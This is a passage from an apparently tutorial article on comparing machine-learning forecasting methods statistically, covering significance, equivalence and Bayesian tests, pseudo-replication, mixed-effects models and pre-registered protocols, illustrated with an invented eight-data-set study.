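| $t$-test (the main test) | 0.024 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | 0.039 |
| Sign test | 0.29 |

The p-values differ because the tests use different amounts of information. The sign test uses only the count of six wins and two losses. The Wilcoxon test also uses the ranking of the differences by size. The two losses were the smallest differences, which would be fairly unlikely if the methods were equally good. The $t$-test uses the actual sizes of the differences.

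The sign test's result is not evidence against the ensemble, because with eight data sets the test can reach significance only if one method wins on all eight. If the ensemble has a 75% chance of winning on each data set, its chance of winning on all eight is $0.75^8=10\%$.

The $t$-test also has a weakness, because one unusually large gain can raise its p-value. Suppose the ensemble had done better on data set 8, with a difference of −9 instead of −4.5. The mean would improve to −2.56, but the standard deviation would grow proportionally more, and the p-value would rise to 0.052. The other two p-values would stay the same. Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon test partly for this reason. The researcher here chose the $t$-test because it gives an interval for the mean gain that can be compared with the margin. Most importantly, the researcher chose the test before seeing the results. Someone who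 ran all three tests and reported the smallest p-value would reject a true null hypothesis too often.

### Why forty runs are not forty observations

Five replications on eight data sets give 40 values of $x$. Suppose the standard deviation of the five values within each data set is 1. The squared deviations of all 40 values from −2.0 then add up to $5\times27=135$ for the differences between data sets and $8\times4\times1=32$ for the differences within them. The standard deviation of the 40 values is $\sqrt{167/39}=2.07$, and a $t$-test that treats them as independent gives

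$$t=\frac{-2.0}{2.07/\sqrt{40}}=-6.1,$$

with a p-value below one in a million.

This is pseudo-replication. Repeated runs on data set 4 all give values around +1 and add almost no information about a ninth data set. By the variance formula for data sets and seeds, training noise accounts for only about 5% of the variance of the overall mean, so even unlimited replications would reduce the standard error from 0.694 to just 0.676.

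The mistake also affects the practical conclusion. The false 95% interval runs from −2.66 to −1.34, so the researcher would report that the gain is certainly larger than the 1% margin, which the correct interval does not support.

### Is the gain large enough to matter?

A statistically significant difference can still be too small to matter. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) simulated two classifiers whose difference was irrelevant in practice. With 50 data sets, the Wilcoxon test rejected the null hypothesis about 25% of the time.

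Equivalence tests address this by comparing the difference with a margin instead of zero. They come from drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the most common version, known as two one-sided tests. Its null hypotheses are that the true mean difference is at or below the lower margin, here −1, and that it is at or above the upper margin, here +1. The two statistics are

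$$t_L=\frac{-2.0-(-1)}{0.694}=-1.44,\qquad t_U=\frac{-2.0-1}{0.694}=-4.32.$$

To show that the methods are equivalent, the researcher must reject both hypotheses, which with eight data sets requires $t_L$ above 1.89 and $t_U$ below −1.89. The second condition holds, so the ensemble is very unlikely to be worse by 1% or more. The first does not, because the data are quite compatible with a gain of more than 1%. The researcher therefore cannot conclude that the methods are equivalent.

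This does not prove that the gain exceeds 1%. Showing that requires a minimum-effect test, whose null hypothesis is that the gain is 1% or less. The statistic is again −1.44, but now it must be below −1.89 to reject the null. The p-value is 0.097, so this test does not reject either.

The 90% confidence interval, from −3.32 to −0.68, leads to the same conclusions. Two methods are equivalent if this interval lies entirely between the margins. According to Riesthuis and Cribbie (2025), in *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?*, a gain exceeds the margin if the whole 90% interval lies beyond it, provided the direction was specified beforehand. Otherwise, they recommend the 95% interval. Here both intervals include −1.

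Lakens lists four possible outcomes when a researcher tests for both a difference and equivalence. The table illustrates them with the invented study and three variations that have the same standard deviation.

| Data sets | Mean | 95% interval | 90% interval | Differs from zero | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −2.0 | −3.64 to −0.36 | −3.32 to −0.68 | yes | no |
| 8 | −1.0 | −2.64 to 0.64 | −2.32 to 0.32 | no | no |
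| 100 | −0.5 | −0.89 to −0.11 | −0.83 to −0.17 | yes | yes |
| 100 | −0.1 | −0.49 to 0.29 | −0.43 to 0.23 | no | yes |

In the third row, the ensemble is better, but by too little to matter to this user. According to Lakens's textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a result like the one in the first row means that there is an effect and that it might be large enough to be meaningful.

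With eight data sets and this much variation, the invented study could not have shown equivalence. The 90% interval extends 1.32 to either side of the mean, so it would not have fitted between −1 and +1 even if the mean had been exactly zero. If the two methods were truly equal, the researcher would need about 35 data sets for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. If the true gain were 2%, the researcher would need about 26 for the same chance of showing that the gain exceeds 1%. The researcher could have worked this out in advance from a rough guess at the standard deviation.

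The conclusion also depends on the margin. With a margin of 0.5%, the test would have shown that the gain exceeds the margin, because the 90% interval ends at −0.68. Riesthuis and Cribbie cite a review in which only 23 of 122 psychology studies with equivalence tests justified their margin. In their own review of minimum-effect tests, they found that researchers sometimes set the margin after collecting the data. When there is no practical basis for choosing a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study has enough power to detect. That is less useful for a forecasting method, since users can usually weigh the gain in accuracy against the extra computation.

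### A Bayesian answer

Many readers would like to know how probable it is that the ensemble is better by more than 1%. A p-value does not answer this. Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016), in *Time for a Change*, argue that researchers should stop using significance tests and calculate such probabilities directly. They call the range between the margins the region of practical equivalence. Their Bayesian version of the signed-rank test works as follows:

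1. Add an artificial ninth value of 0 to the eight results. It represents the prior, the assumption made before seeing the data, and counts half as much as a real data set.
2. Draw random weights for the nine values, which sum to one. This imitates uncertainty about how common each kind of data set is in the population.
3. Average every pair of values, including each value with itself, and multiply the two weights. Add up these products separately for averages below −1, from −1 to 1, and above 1.
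4. Record which of the three ranges has the largest total.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times (Benavoli and colleagues use 150,000 draws) and report how often each range came first.

In the invented study, the range below −1 is the most probable of the three in about 86% of draws, the region of practical equivalence in about 14%, and the range above 1 almost never. Benavoli and colleagues suggest deciding only at 95%, so 86% is too low to conclude that the gain is larger than 1%.

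This calculation is coarse because it uses only eight data sets. Three of the pair averages are exactly −1, which the test counts as equivalent. If they were slightly lower, the 86% would become about 93%. The artificial value has about 6% of the total weight here, compared with less than 1% in the paper's example with 54 data sets.

A simpler Bayesian calculation gives nearly the same answer. With a prior that favours no particular mean, the $t$ distribution behind the confidence interval also describes the probable values of the true mean. The probability of a gain above 1% is 90%, and the probability of equivalence is about 10%. The 90% is one minus the 0.097 from the minimum-effect test, after rounding. Both methods use the same evidence from the data, but the Bayesian result is easier to use in a decision.

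The margin matters more when there are many data sets. Benavoli and colleagues compared two nearly identical decision-tree programs on 54 data sets. The Wilcoxon test found a significant difference (p < 0.001), while the Bayesian test gave an almost 100% probability that the programs were equivalent. For two relatives of the naive Bayes classifier, the Wilcoxon p-value was 0.65, which on its own is not evidence that they were equal. The Bayesian test gave a 96% probability that they were equivalent.

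Benavoli and colleagues defined equivalence as a difference in accuracy of less than one percentage point. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) warns against using the test with other measures until someone has proposed suitable margins for them. Forecast errors have no standard margin, so the warning applies to them. The paper also calls the test problematic for comparing many methods at once.

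### Resampling and modelling both levels

The tests so far use only the eight means. A two-level bootstrap uses all 40 values and keeps them grouped by data set. It draws data sets with replacement, as the paired bootstrap does, then draws five replications with replacement within each drawn data set before averaging. Because the two methods' training runs are not paired, the researcher can resample each method's runs separately within a data set.

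For the invented study the interval is roughly −3.3 to −0.7, again narrower than the $t$-interval because there are so few data sets. Resampling only the replications would give about −2.3 to −1.7, but that interval applies only to retraining on the same eight data sets. The two-level bootstrap is more useful with several dozen data sets, or for quantities that have no simple formula, such as average ranks.

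The earlier equation for data sets and seeds, $x_{ds}=\mu+a_d+e_{ds}$, is a simple mixed-effects model with $a_d$ as its random effect. Standard software estimates the mean difference $\mu$ and the variances of $a_d$ and $e_{ds}$. When every data set has the same number of replications, the usual fit gives the same result as the $t$-test on the means, a difference of −2.0 with a standard error of 0.694. The model is worth using when the number of replications varies between data sets, for example because some training runs failed, or when the researcher wants to include a property of the data sets, such as their frequency.

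The p-value also depends on how the software calculates it. A common choice is the likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the model fits with and without $\mu$. Here its statistic is $8\ln(59/27)=6.25$, and the usual chi-squared approximation gives a p-value of 0.012, half that of the $t$-test. The approximation assumes many data sets, and with only eight it gives p-values that are too small.

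Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Time Series Forecasting based on Solana Digital Asset Dataset*, used such a test on forecasts of the market value of 1,584 cryptocurrency tokens. Their model is

$$e_{ij}=\mu+\alpha_j+b_i+\varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $e_{ij}$ is the error of forecaster $j$ on token $i$, $\alpha_j$ is the effect of the forecaster and $b_i$ allows some tokens to be harder to forecast than others. The mixed-effects test and a Friedman test both found significant differences between the forecasters. But all the test forecasts cover the same three days in March 2025. A market-wide price movement on those days could have favoured one forecaster on hundreds of tokens at once, and $b_i$ does not account for that.

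The same equation would cause a different problem in the invented study, because it has a term for the difficulty of each data set but none for how much the ensemble's advantage varies between data sets. Fitting it to the logarithms of all 80 errors would give a $t$ of about −7.6, again exaggerated by pseudo-replication. With repeated training runs, the model needs a random effect for each combination of method and data set.

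*Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* describes a related Bayesian model. It jointly estimates the true difference on each data set and the mean difference across all of them, and accounts for noisier results on some data sets. The model can detect equivalence, but it may have less power than the Wilcoxon test to detect a real difference.

### A protocol frozen in advance

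Varshavskiy, Shulgin and colleagues (2026) followed a published plan of this kind in *MarathonTS*. They compared 30 methods for generating long artificial time series on nine hourly data sets, with ten seeds each. They judged each method partly by training forecasting models on its artificial series and testing them on real data. They fixed the plan on 21 October 2026, ran the main experiment from 24 to 26 October, and labelled every later change to the analysis as exploratory.

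The plan has most of the parts described above. It uses the data set as the unit of analysis for general conclusions, computes intervals with a two-level bootstrap, and applies one Holm correction across ten main tests. If a forecasting model cannot be trained on an artificial series, the plan gives it the score of a model that learned nothing, or the worst score of any method if that is lower. Leaving such failures out would have rewarded methods that fail on difficult data sets.

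A method counts as better or worse only if the test is significant after correction and the median effect is larger than the margin. It counts as the same only if it passes an equivalence test. Any other result is inconclusive. One of the main tests examined whether smoothing the joins between generated pieces affects forecasts 24 hours ahead. Smoothing made them worse, with a corrected p-value of 0.03, but the median effect was only 0.77 of the margin. The result was therefore inconclusive, although it would have counted as a finding based on significance alone.

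This rule is still more lenient than a minimum-effect test, because only the estimate has to exceed the margin. The invented ensemble would count as better under this rule, because its p-value is below 0.05 with either the $t$-test or the Wilcoxon test, and its median of −2.25 is beyond the margin of −1. The rule is reasonable for choosing a method, but it does not establish that the true gain exceeds the margin.

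The margin is the weakest part of the plan. Varshavskiy and colleagues based it on how much the results of a simple random method change from seed to seed, so it does not represent how large a difference would matter to a user. It is also unstable, since it comes from only ten seeds. In one group of comparisons, 435 results counted as equivalent, but only 144 of them stayed equivalent whatever the order of the seeds. With half the margin, smoothing would have counted as worse, and with twice the margin it would have counted as equivalent to no smoothing.

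The plan was also not completely blind. Earlier on the day they froze the plan, Varshavskiy and colleagues had finished a smaller run on the same data sets with many of the same methods. That run included the methods in the smoothing comparison, so they could already have known roughly how that comparison would turn out. It would be stricter to publish the plan before any run on the test data.

### What to report

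The conclusion of the invented study could read: "On data sets like these, the ensemble's error was 2.0% lower than the tuned single model's (95% interval 0.4% to 3.6%, eight data sets, $p=0.024$). We could not establish whether the gain exceeds 1%." The paper should also include:

- the claim, the unit of analysis and the date on which the plan was fixed
- the training budget of each method and which steps each replication repeated
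- the difference on every data set, with its spread across replications
- the equivalence margin, the reason for it and the result of the tests against it
- any failed runs and how the analysis treated them
- all other tests and comparisons, and any changes made after seeing results
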